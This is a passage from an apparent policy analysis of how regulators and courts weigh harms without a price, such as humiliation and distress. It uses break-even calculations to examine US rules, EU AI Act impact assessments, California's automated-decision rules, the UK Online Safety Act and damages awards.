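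Executive Order 14192, which withdrew the 2023 circular, may matter more for unpriced benefits than either version of the guide. Published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), it requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The budget office also sets an annual limit on the total cost each agency's new rules may add. Neither requirement accounts for benefits. A $50 million rule that spares 20,000 people a humiliation uses up as much of the limit as a $50 million rule that achieves nothing. Sinden had criticised such budgets years earlier, comparing them to a business that chooses its investments by looking only at expenses. The order makes exceptions, such as for rules that a statute requires.

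When an agency repeals a rule, the benefits of the old rule become costs of the repeal, and benefits without a price are easy to leave out. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that the Trump administration's agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

The executive orders themselves give outsiders little recourse against a poor analysis, though courts can still overturn a rule as arbitrary. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule tells it how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026). *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a 2025 article on the revision, finds that most commenters argued about the circular's wording and paid less attention to how agencies would put it into practice.

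### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis is the step that lets an agency compare an unpriced benefit with a cost in dollars. The agency calculates how much each prevented harm would have to be worth for the rule to pay for itself:

break-even value per harm = (cost − priced benefits) ÷ number of harms prevented

Take an invented rule against sexualised fakes. It costs $50 million a year, brings $10 million in priced benefits such as saved police time, and prevents 20,000 cases:

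($50 million − $10 million) ÷ 20,000 = $2,000

Officials now only need to decide whether preventing a humiliation is worth at least $2,000, which is much easier than deciding exactly how much preventing one is worth.

The break-even value is only as reliable as the estimate of how many cases the rule would prevent. If the rule prevented 5,000 cases, the break-even value would rise to $8,000 per case, and if it prevented 80,000, the value would fall to $500. When nobody knows how many cases a rule will prevent, the agency can only say that the number of cases times the value of preventing each one must come to $40 million for the rule to break even.

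Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, suggests looking for upper or lower limits on the missing value. If good evidence showed that victims would value the harm at $3,000 or more, the hypothetical rule would pass, even if the true figure were far higher. If the value could not exceed $1,500, the rule would fail. Agencies can sometimes find a limit by comparing the harm with one that already has a price. If a rule's break-even value were $12 million per humiliation, an agency that values preventing a death at $9 million could justify the rule only by treating a humiliation as worse than a death.

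When the agency can find neither a limit nor a useful comparison, Sunstein wants it to state what it does not know and the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. This shows what has to be judged but leaves the judgement open. He concedes that in rare cases officials may simply have to choose.

An average can also mislead. In the example, the images might have wrecked the lives of 1,000 of the 20,000 victims. If preventing each of those cases were worth $40,000, they alone would cover the $40 million, even if preventing the other 19,000 were worth nothing. An official who pictures a typical case and decides that preventing it is worth less than $2,000 would reject a rule that the worst cases justify.

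Congress's priorities can help officials decide whether benefits they cannot price are enough to justify a rule. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) describes an EPA rule for which the agency could not quantify some of the risks and relied partly on Congress's policy of protecting the most vulnerable people. This works only where a statute states such a priority. A law against disability discrimination, for example, gives officials a reason to put weight on independence and equal treatment. They get very little guidance from a law that only tells an agency to regulate in the public interest.

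Sinden describes other methods that let agencies avoid the comparison. Under a feasibility standard, they require the strictest protection that is technically and economically achievable. In cost-effectiveness analysis, they compare different ways of reaching the same goal. If one programme prevents humiliations for $2,500 each and another does so for $2,000, an agency can choose the second without putting a monetary value on a humiliation. But cost-effectiveness analysis cannot show whether either programme is worth having.

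### Prison rape, toilets and reversing cars

| Rule | Costs and priced benefits | What had no price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison rape (Justice Department, 2012) | Cost: $468.5 million a year. Benefits: a value for one avoided rape, but no total | The rule's overall effect | Adopted |
| Accessible toilets (Justice Department, 2010) | Costs exceeded priced benefits by $32.6 million a year for one door design and $19.1 million for another | Safety, independence, and avoiding stigma and humiliation | Adopted |
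| Rear visibility (Transportation Department, 2014) | Cost: $546–620 million, possibly $924 million. Benefits: $265–396 million, possibly $595 million | Parents' anguish, fairness to old and disabled people, easier parking | Adopted |

The prison rule required prisons to improve monitoring and security. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) reports that the Justice Department estimated the value of preventing one rape but gave no total because it did not know how many rapes the rule would prevent.

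In such a case the formula works the other way round. Dividing the cost by the value of preventing one rape gives the number the rule must prevent. At an invented value of $300,000, that is:

$468.5 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 1,560 rapes a year

The department had estimated that more than 200,000 people were sexually abused in American prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. Not all of these cases were rapes, but a reduction of 1,560 would be less than 1% of the total. Someone could think $300,000 is far too low a value for such an injury and still conclude that the rule was worthwhile.

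The toilet standards called for more space in single-user toilet rooms, so that people could move from a wheelchair to the toilet without help. The Justice Department priced benefits such as the time this would save, but for one door design the costs still exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million. The department divided that shortfall by the 677 million times a year it expected people with the relevant disabilities to use the improved rooms. The standard would break even if those users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. For the other design, with only 8.7 million expected uses a year, they would have to value these benefits at about $2.20 a visit.

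Five cents sounds like nothing, partly because the department worked it out per visit. For someone who used such a room 500 times a year, it would come to about $24, which is still a small sum for being able to use a toilet alone. Sunstein asks readers to imagine that wheelchair users would pay $200 a year for this, and argues that even then the government should not automatically treat $200 as the benefit's value. (Whether anyone should price dignity at all is a larger dispute.)

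The rear-visibility rule, which in practice meant a camera in every new car, has the widest range of estimated net benefits. Its priced benefits ranged from $49 million above its costs to $659 million below them, depending on the figures used. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions. The Transportation Department argued that the standard value of a life might be too low here, because many of the victims are very young and because a parent who accidentally kills their own child may suffer for life.

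The parents' anguish is psychological harm, and the department took it seriously without pricing it. But it also listed a much more ordinary benefit, easier parking. Americans were buying roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so a $200 million shortfall comes to about $12.50 per vehicle. Many drivers would probably pay that much for help with parking. Because the department weighed all the unpriced benefits together, its decision does not show whether the parents' anguish decided the matter or added nothing.

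These rules show that American agencies sometimes give weight to benefits they cannot price. They are weaker evidence of how much weight agencies usually give dignity, because Sunstein chose hard cases to illustrate his method and two of the three rules date from his time at OIRA. The toilet standards would also have passed if officials had given dignity almost any positive value, so they do not show that officials would accept a large cost to protect it.

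### How often agencies leave benefits out

Masur and Posner reviewed all the major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. They found far more failures to price costs and benefits than they could describe, and concluded that in most cases the agencies could have priced at least some of the missing effects. The Department of Agriculture, for example, adopted new school lunch standards that it estimated would cost $3.189 billion. It put no dollar value on the benefits because it lacked evidence on how better meals would affect obesity and other health problems.

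Leaving a benefit unpriced can therefore help a rule, and Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes prefer to do so. An official who publishes a benefit estimate below the rule's cost has to explain an embarrassing result, may have to defend it in court, and will face competing figures from the regulated companies. Calling the benefit unquantifiable avoids these problems. If they are right, some unpriced benefits get more weight than a careful estimate would give them.

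A rule can pass even when its unpriced benefits count for too little. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which limited greenhouse gases from power stations, had estimated net benefits of $49–84 billion by 2030, although the EPA had left out many effects, including illness and deaths from ozone. Its priced benefits already exceeded its costs, but Masur and Posner point out that including the missing effects might have justified an even stricter limit. Break-even analysis does not catch this underweighting, because agencies normally use it when priced benefits fall short of costs.

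Sinden's figures cover only the EPA. She reviewed 45 of its analyses of major rules from 2002 to 2015. In 36 of them (80%), the agency had not quantified whole categories of benefits that it had itself described as "important", "significant" or "substantial". The agency's own descriptions are a useful benchmark because they can't be dismissed as a critic's opinion.

Most of these omissions resulted from a lack of data. The EPA often did not know how many people or animals a pollutant would harm, or how badly. The problem therefore extends beyond dignity and distress to physical illness, where better studies could fill many of the gaps.

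Both samples include only rules that agencies issued, so they miss any rule that officials dropped because its benefits looked small on paper. Unpriced benefits probably received the least weight in those decisions. The counts show that agencies often leave benefits out of the total, but not how often this changes a decision.

The two studies lead to opposite recommendations. Masur and Posner want agencies to make an informed guess at the value of an unpriced benefit rather than count it as zero. The Justice Department might have guessed that its prison rule would prevent 2,000 rapes a year, then measured the result and corrected the figure. Masur and Posner would also make different agencies use the same values. Sinden thinks the partial totals in formal analyses are misleading at best and prefers a looser weighing of pros and cons. Her approach is less likely to give a false impression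 of accuracy, but outsiders would find it harder to notice when officials have given a harm almost no weight.

### The mercury rule

The EPA's limit on mercury from power plants is the best-known rule that unpriced benefits seem to have hurt. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. For mercury itself, it priced only some of the harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish during pregnancy, at about $5 million. The estimated cost was therefore $1,920 for every dollar of priced mercury benefit. The agency described memory loss, behavioural problems, heart disease and damage to the immune system at length but did not price them.

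In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in *Michigan v. EPA*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". Masur and Posner conclude that the EPA lost because it decided not to price the other benefits.

But the ruling did not oblige agencies to count unpriced benefits as zero, though the lopsided figures may well have influenced the judges. The EPA lost because it had treated cost as irrelevant when it decided whether to regulate. Sinden points out that the majority expressly declined to require an analysis that gives every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value. A lower court then left the rule in force while the EPA reconsidered, and in 2016 the agency reaffirmed its decision to regulate.

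The comparison with $5 million also leaves out most of the benefits the EPA had priced. The equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, and the agency valued the reduction in particles at $37–90 billion a year. With that included, the priced benefits were several times the cost.

### A benefit that lost its price

The EPA has stopped assigning a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which contribute to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death. Its analysis of a rule for gas turbines, released on 12 January 2026, gave no such value, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change applies to all proposals from the agency's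 air office, including the repeal of limits on power plants' greenhouse gases.

The EPA says it stopped pricing the effects of these emissions because its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It says it will keep estimating emissions and will price their effects again once it is confident enough in its models. The concern about precision has some merit, because a single dollar figure can hide a long chain of assumptions about how pollution spreads, how many people it kills and what people would pay to avoid the risk. The agency also argues that the effects have become more uncertain as the air has become cleaner.

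Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the EPA had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades, and that the new analysis includes only the costs to industry. Uncertainty about the benefits is a reason to publish a range rather than to remove them and keep the costs, which are also estimates.

The turbine rule shows what readers lose when the EPA stops pricing health benefits. The rule costs about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. The EPA's 2024 analysis put the health benefits at $27–92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, but that analysis assessed an earlier version of the rule, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Break-even analysis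 would still be possible. At $9 million per life, preventing three early deaths a year would cover the rule's cost. But the agency now reports tonnes of pollution, so readers would have to estimate how many deaths those tonnes cause.

Early deaths are among the easiest harms to price, and agencies have decades of research on them. The EPA stopped pricing them in this case because it raised the level of confidence it required. Research on the value of preventing humiliation or distress is much thinner, so an agency that applied the same standard to those harms would probably never price them.

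## What have cost-benefit analyses of AI rules counted?

Officials who assess AI rules have only this limited research on humiliation and distress to work with. Four sets of official analyses, two from the European Commission, one from California and one from the UK, show how governments have dealt with this. The UK analyses concern the Online Safety Act, which covers AI-generated content that people share online, although it is not an AI law.

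### The AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared several ways of regulating AI, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. The Commission preferred binding rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

It built its cost estimate from the bottom up. For one system, it allowed €2,763 for work on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for providing information, or about €10,800 in all. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so it lowered the figure to €6,000–7,000. It put this at roughly 4–5% of the cost of developing an average system, which it assumed to be €170,000. Applied to the highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, that share comes to about €3 billion. The Commission then assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk:

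€3 billion × 5–15% = €150–450 million

It published this as €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for verifying that systems comply.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives totals and percentages for the costs of AI rules but describes the benefits only in words. A table attached to the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable". A note explains that this means "impossible to calculate" and gives the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example.

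The Commission left out other effects besides dignity. It put safety in the same row, although governments routinely price deaths and injuries. It also left out the main benefits to business, which were greater trust in AI and faster uptake. It called these "not directly quantifiable", meaning that it could in theory calculate them, but only with far more data or many assumptions.

The cost estimate needed large assumptions too. The Commission acknowledged that it could not be precise because lawmakers had not yet decided which systems would be high-risk, but it was evidently more willing to guess at costs than at benefits. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a substitute assessment, partly because the sectors covered by the high-risk label might make up as much as 35% of the European economy. If 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the Commission's formula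 would give a cost of about €1 billion. This is only a rough check, because Voss's figure is a share of the economy, not of AI systems.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the European Commission's impact assessments, gave the Commission little reason to put figures on rights in its assessment of the AI Act. The board rejected the first version after a meeting in December 2020. It asked for clearer definitions, a fuller set of options, and information on how large the costs were and whether they would keep small companies out of the market, but it did not ask for figures on rights. When the board approved the second version, the only improvement it still asked for concerned costs, including the method and sources behind the figures.

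The lack of figures for benefits mattered most when the European Commission compared its preferred option with binding rules for all AI. The Commission thought universal rules might protect fundamental rights better, but they would cost about €3 billion for compliance and another €1–3 billion for verification. It called them disproportionate because it judged, without a figure, that the additional benefits would be small or non-existent.

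A break-even calculation would have made this judgement easier to check. Universal rules would have cost €3.4–5.8 billion more than the preferred option. The EU has about 450 million residents:

€3.4–5.8 billion ÷ 450 million ≈ €8–13 per resident

Many people would refuse to pay that much to extend the rules to spam filters and factory sensors, which pose little risk to rights. The Commission also had a rights-based argument that heavy burdens could stop companies from developing useful low-risk systems, such as tools that detect bias. It might therefore have made the same choice even if it had assigned dignity a monetary value.

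Elsewhere in the assessment, the Commission ranked a right above money without giving the right a monetary value. It imagined recruitment software that would be profitable only if the provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women, and wrote that the right to non-discrimination would prevail over the lost business. This commits the Commission to little, since it thought the requirements were very unlikely to keep such software off the European market.

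The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 without putting a monetary value on its main benefits. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has offered no specific method for calculating risk, in either the 2021 assessment or its later guidelines. Lawmakers instead used their judgement to sort AI systems into risk levels.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone and loosen parts of the AI Act. The proposal belonged to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Compliance costs that had counted against the AI Act in 2021 now counted in favour of amending it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated these savings:

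| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Postpone the high-risk rules | €68–204 million |
| Move supervision of some systems to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems that providers consider exempt | €148,500 |
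| **Total** | **€297–433 million** |

The Commission estimated that about 222,750 companies with ten or more employees use AI. At least half of the total depends on its assumption that the training duty costs each of them up to €1,000 beyond what it would spend anyway. If the true figure were €500, the saving on training would halve.

The estimate for postponing the high-risk rules rests on a survey. Technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, so the Commission asked companies how much more compliance would cost without them. One in five expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The Commission arrived at an average of 34%, which is what one gets by using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no figure:

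(0.20 × 80%) + (0.133 × 65%) + (0.267 × 35%) + (0.40 × 0%) ≈ 34%

The average among companies that gave a figure would be about 57%, so the Commission's estimate is cautious. Still, it shows that officials can price something even when two-fifths of the answers are missing.

The European Commission acknowledged that postponing its AI rules could delay their benefits for fundamental rights, including human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. It did not quantify these benefits or estimate how many people would go without protection. It argued that applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly, which would restrict companies' freedom to conduct a business, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate".

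The freedom to conduct a business is a fundamental right in the EU, so the European Commission counted the burden on companies twice, as a sum in euros and as a restriction of that right. For people whom the rules would have protected, it described the loss in words but gave no sum in euros.

The €68–204 million saved by postponement comes to about 15–45 cents a year for each of 450 million residents. If the average resident values a year of the delayed protections at more than that, the delay costs more than it saves. The Commission did not estimate how much protection the delay sacrifices. It may be less than a full year's worth, because rules without standards might have protected people poorly.

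The smallest saving in the table, from removing a registration requirement, is the hardest to defend. Under the AI Act, a provider can declare a system exempt from the high-risk rules if it thinks the system poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system. The Commission estimated that registration would cost up to 1,485 companies €100 each. Registration would pay for itself if it prevented 372 wrongs a year as serious as the data transfer for which an EU court awarded €400. The Commission called the burden unjustified because exempt systems do not pose significant risk. But providers make that judgment themselves, and the register helps outsiders find out when they are wrong.

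The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the wider package of measures containing the Digital Omnibus would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. It also criticised the Commission for proposing substantive changes without a comprehensive impact assessment.

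EU lawmakers reached a deal on the AI amendments on 7 May 2026. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from ECNL, a European organisation that defends civil society, reports that lawmakers rejected some of the most dangerous changes but rolled back protections for fundamental rights. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

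### The nudification ban

The same deal added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate material without consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban is based on the rights of the people depicted, and lawmakers did not need to show a net monetary gain. A company that sells a nudification app cannot defend it by proving that customers would pay more for the images than victims would pay to prevent them. This is good evidence that harm to a person's dignity can decide the outcome without being assigned a monetary value.

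It is weaker evidence that lawmakers would accept a large cost to prevent such a harm, because apps that make fake nude images of strangers have few legitimate uses, and a company with a general image model can comply by building in safeguards. The large number of such images made with Grok a few months earlier had also made the harm unusually visible.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, agrees that the harms are severe but objects to how lawmakers handled them. Lawmakers put the ban into a file presented as technical simplification, although the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. They also continued to permit emotion recognition on migrants, which AlgorithmWatch considers an abuse of rights. The Commission's analysis assigned no monetary value to the harm from either fake nudes or emotion recognition on migrants, so the lack of a value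 cannot explain why lawmakers banned one and not the other.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decision-making. The rules on automated decision-making give people information about how companies use software to make significant decisions about them and, in some cases, a right to opt out. The agency argued qualitatively that the rules would increase transparency, fairness and people's control over their personal information.

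In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), Behnke, Chang and colleagues analysed the rules for the agency and estimated a direct cost to businesses of $3.5 billion. In their model of the state's economy, this cost also reduced investment by $31 billion and employment by 98,000 full-time jobs, before the trend reversed in later years.

The only benefits they priced were avoided losses from seven cybercrimes, such as identity theft and ransomware. They expected Californians to report $2.4 billion in such losses in 2027. They assumed that victims report only 20% of losses, which means multiplying by five, and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of them:

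$2.4 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $1.5 billion

For 2036, the same calculation gives $66.3 billion, because they expected reported losses to reach $105.2 billion by then.

Each step is open to doubt. The reporting rate comes from victims of a single type of ransomware. The 12.6% comes from a global survey which found that data breaches cost more at companies that broke existing cybersecurity rules. The forecast is even more doubtful, since it projects that losses will grow 44-fold in nine years. Behnke and colleagues calculated annual growth by dividing the total growth in past losses by the number of years, then evidently compounded the result. This method gives an annual growth rate of 100% for a loss that rises from $100 to $900 over eight years, but the compound rate is about 32%.

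Behnke and colleagues gave no dollar benefit for the rules on automated decisions, because they had no data. They described the personal harms that the whole package of rules might prevent, including discrimination, reputational harm, fear, anxiety and stress. They also cited research on the depression and sense of violation that people can feel after a data breach. They wrote that the vast majority of the expected benefits could not be quantified.

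The package's priced benefits still exceeded its costs in the long run, but those benefits came from the audits and risk assessments. The analysis counted only costs for the rules on automated decisions, so narrowing them appeared to save money without losing any benefits.

The package became narrower before the agency's board approved it 5–0 in July 2025, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval*. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, had complained that the proposed definition of automated decision-making left out many harmful uses, and wanted it to include systems that assist a human decision-maker. The lack of a benefit stated in dollars may have made the package easier to narrow, but the economic assessment cannot show that this was the reason.

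California's Office of Administrative Law gave final approval that September, Mondaq reported. Companies must comply with the automated-decision rules from 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

### How Britain priced online harm

The UK government's *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment* put a monetary value on seven harms: child sexual exploitation involving contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, fraud and cyberbullying. Much of the damage from cyberstalking and cyberbullying is psychological.

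The UK has an established way of pricing distress. The Home Office estimates the cost of a crime by adding up spending on prevention, police and courts, victims' medical care and lost work, and the physical and emotional harm they suffer. To price emotional harm, its economists multiply the share of victims who suffer an effect by how much it lowers their quality of life, how long it lasts, and the value of a year in full health.

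Suppose that half of all bullying victims become anxious, that the anxiety lowers their quality of life by 10% for six months, and that a healthy year is worth £70,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the method works:

0.5 × 10% × 0.5 years × £70,000 = £1,750 per victim

A price calculated this way includes distress, but it includes humiliation only to the extent that humiliation makes people feel or function worse. If a man never learns that strangers are laughing at a fake video of him, his humiliation adds nothing to the price.

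The government used its totals for a break-even analysis. In the UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, an assessment of the draft law, officials calculated that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the priced harms by 3.1%, a benefit of about £201 million a year. The total they started from was therefore:

£201 million ÷ 3.1% ≈ £6.5 billion a year

The break-even point later fell to 2.1% and then to 1.3%, according to the UK government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024). At 1.3%, a 3% reduction in the harms would bring benefits worth about 2.3 times the law's cost. The government considers its approach very conservative because so much online harm is difficult to price.

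Policy changes account for some of the fall in the percentage of harm that the law must prevent, but the list of harms also changed. The final version dropped intimidation of public figures from the draft's list and added fraud. Fraud losses are large and relatively easy to count, so adding them raises the total harm and lowers the percentage. The case for the law may therefore look stronger partly because officials replaced a mainly personal harm with a mainly financial one. Neither list has a separate entry for defamation or for intimate images shared without consent.

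The UK government also put monetary values on the Online Safety Bill's costs. Iptegrity's *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill* reports that the government expected companies to spend £1.7 billion on content moderation over ten years. The government's *Overview of expected impact of changes to the Online Safety Bill* estimates that checking users' ages would cost another £17.9–89.6 million.

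Officials put a monetary value on the harms but used the benefits of preventing them only to find the law's break-even point. Because nobody knew how much harm the law would prevent, they left those benefits out of its net present social value, the figure meant to sum up its gains and losses. That figure therefore includes the cost of moderating content but not the value of preventing abuse.

Parliament passed the law in 2023 anyway. The two earlier figures could have influenced the vote, but the 1.3% figure came out a year later.

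### Did the missing prices change the rules?

| Analysis | Costs priced | Benefits priced | Personal harms without a price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU, 2021) | €100–500 million for compliance, about €100 million for verification | None | All violations of fundamental rights | Binding rules for high-risk AI only |
| Digital Omnibus, AI part (EU, 2025) | None for delayed protection | €297–433 million a year in savings | Delayed protection of dignity, privacy and equality | High-risk rules postponed, nudification ban added |
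| Privacy and automated decisions (California, 2024) | $3.5 billion in direct costs | $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036, all from less cybercrime | Reputational harm, psychological harm and discrimination | Rules narrowed, then approved |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2024) | Content moderation, age checks and other compliance | Seven harms, for break-even analysis only | Defamation and intimate image abuse, as separate harms | Law passed in 2023 |

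Officials priced the burden on business in all four cases, but only those in the UK also priced protection from personal harm. Four cases are too few to show how common this is, especially since the UK's analysis is notable mainly for pricing such harms.

Officials have left costs as well as benefits unpriced. In the Digital Omnibus, they priced the benefits but not the costs. In 2021, the Commission put no price on businesses' gains from greater trust in AI, or on the limits that the AI Act places on the freedom of art and science. Officials tended to price things for which someone keeps accounts, such as staff time, audits and stolen money, and companies have more of these than people who have been humiliated.

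Harms can influence legislation even when officials have not put a price on them. The AI Act, the nudification ban and California's rules all became law although officials had not priced the personal harms these measures were meant to prevent. The Online Safety Act also passed, although its official bottom line excluded such harms.

The prices may have had more influence on how strict the rules were. The Commission rejected universal AI rules as too expensive, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, and California narrowed its package. In each case, officials had a figure for what companies would save, but none for the dignity, reputation or peace of mind that people might lose. Some of these choices had other good reasons, since most AI systems pose little risk to anyone's rights and the European standards were late. The postponement is the most likely case of underweighting. On the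 Commission's own figures, the break-even value of the lost protection would have been less than 50 cents per resident, and the Commission never asked whether the protection was worth more.

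## How do courts put money on dignity, reputation and distress?

Unlike those officials, judges and juries have to name a sum when someone proves humiliation or distress and the law allows compensation for it. According to *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), about half of tort law involves awards for injuries that are hard to express in money.

The size of a court award depends on how much the victim suffered, but also on where they sue, which law applies and who decides the case. Risk assessments therefore can't simply use these sums as the prices they lack.

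### How courts arrive at a figure

Non-economic damages compensate for pain, distress, humiliation or lost reputation, as opposed to lost wages or medical bills. In the simplest case, the victim proves the harm. For example, a woman whose colleagues shared a fake nude of her might describe months of sleeplessness, and her doctor might confirm it. A judge would then look at awards in similar cases, but an American jury usually has to choose a figure without hearing what other juries awarded.

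Defamation law often lets victims recover damages without proving that they were harmed. Few people can find out who believed a lie about them or which job offers it lost them, so courts presume that some statements, such as a false accusation of a crime, did damage. When the statement concerns a matter of public interest, American courts award presumed damages only if the claimant shows "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

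Some claimants ask only for nominal damages. In 2017 a jury in Denver awarded the singer Taylor Swift the $1 she had requested from a radio host who had groped her.

Legislatures sometimes fix the amount themselves. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that wilfully breaks the rules on credit reports owes each victim $100 to $1,000, even if the victim can't prove a loss. Fixed sums make small claims worth bringing and deter offenders, so they may be far above or below what a typical victim suffered.

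Caps, by contrast, reduce some awards. An American employee who proves intentional sex discrimination can recover at most $50,000 for distress and punitive damages combined from an employer with 100 or fewer staff, and at most $300,000 from one with more than 500. The limit depends on the employer's size, though humiliation presumably hurts just as much at a small firm. Congress set these limits in 1991 and has never raised them, so inflation has cut their value by more than half.

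Punitive damages are the part of an award most likely to mislead a risk assessor. On the standard economic account, they make up for the wrongdoers who escape:

total damages = harm ÷ probability that the wrongdoer has to pay

Suppose a company does $10,000 of harm to someone, and companies have to pay for such harm in only one case in ten. Total damages should then be $100,000, of which $90,000 is punitive. Treating the whole award as the victim's harm would overstate that harm tenfold.

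### England's bands for injured feelings

Employment tribunals in England and Wales have something close to a price list. Moore Barlow's *Vento bands update for 2026/2027* explains that tribunals use the Vento bands in discrimination and whistleblowing cases to compensate people for hurt, distress, humiliation and sometimes degradation. Psychiatric injury is a separate matter, so a claimant doesn't need a diagnosis. The current figures come from Walker and Clarke (2026), in *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury*, and apply to claims made from 6 April 2026:

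| Band | Award |
|---|---|
| Lower (less serious cases) | £1,300–12,600 |
| Middle | £12,600–37,700 |
| Upper (the most serious cases) | £37,700–62,900 |
| Most exceptional cases | Can exceed £62,900 |

The bands take their name from Angela Vento, a police officer in West Yorkshire who won a sex discrimination case. The tribunal valued the injury to her feelings at £50,000, the first appeal court at £25,000 and the Court of Appeal, in 2002, at £18,000. The Court of Appeal introduced the bands to make awards more consistent, and the tribunals' presidents now raise them every year with inflation.

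A tribunal using the bands first decides how serious a case is compared with others, then chooses a number, so the bands are a good guide to relative severity. The top of the upper band is about 48 times the bottom of the lower one. The bands are a poorer guide to absolute value. Doubling every figure would not have changed the ranking, and the Court of Appeal chose the original limits to fit other awards and public opinion, without asking what victims would have paid to avoid the injury.

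### Claims that never reach a figure

Many victims of the same kinds of harm get nothing because a legal rule bars their claim before anyone values the harm. In many American states, a person distressed by someone else's carelessness can recover damages only if they also had a physical injury, physical symptoms or a narrow escape from physical danger. If the defendant caused the distress on purpose, the victim must normally show that the conduct was extreme and outrageous and that the distress was severe. English negligence law requires a recognised psychiatric illness.

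Courts have these rules because distress is easy to fake, almost everyone causes some, and a company that had to pay for every upset customer might stop offering useful services. But the rules fit chatbots badly. A chatbot can't physically injure anyone by itself, so a user whom it leaves frightened for months may lose in court for lack of a physical injury or diagnosable illness, however bad those months were.

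A court may award no money even for a proven insult to dignity. A physical therapy clinic refused to provide a sign language interpreter for Jane Cummings, who was deaf and legally blind. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that victims of discrimination could not recover damages for emotional distress under the laws she relied on, which apply to organisations that accept federal money. An English court could have compensated her for injured feelings.

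*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how US federal courts apply the requirement of a concrete injury. TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. A jury awarded each of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit $984.22 in statutory damages and more than $6,000 in punitive damages.

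The Supreme Court divided the group by whether TransUnion had been shown to have sent their reports to businesses. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 people, and the court accepted that this resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert on file, but there was no proof that TransUnion had shown it to a business in the relevant period. The court compared these alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

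This makes sense for reputational harm, because nobody's opinion of those 6,332 people had changed. It is less convincing for distress, because someone who discovers the alert could be badly frightened even if no car dealer has seen it. The court did not decide whether such fear would be enough to sue. Some of the people it turned away could still sue in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule.

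### Europe's lower bar

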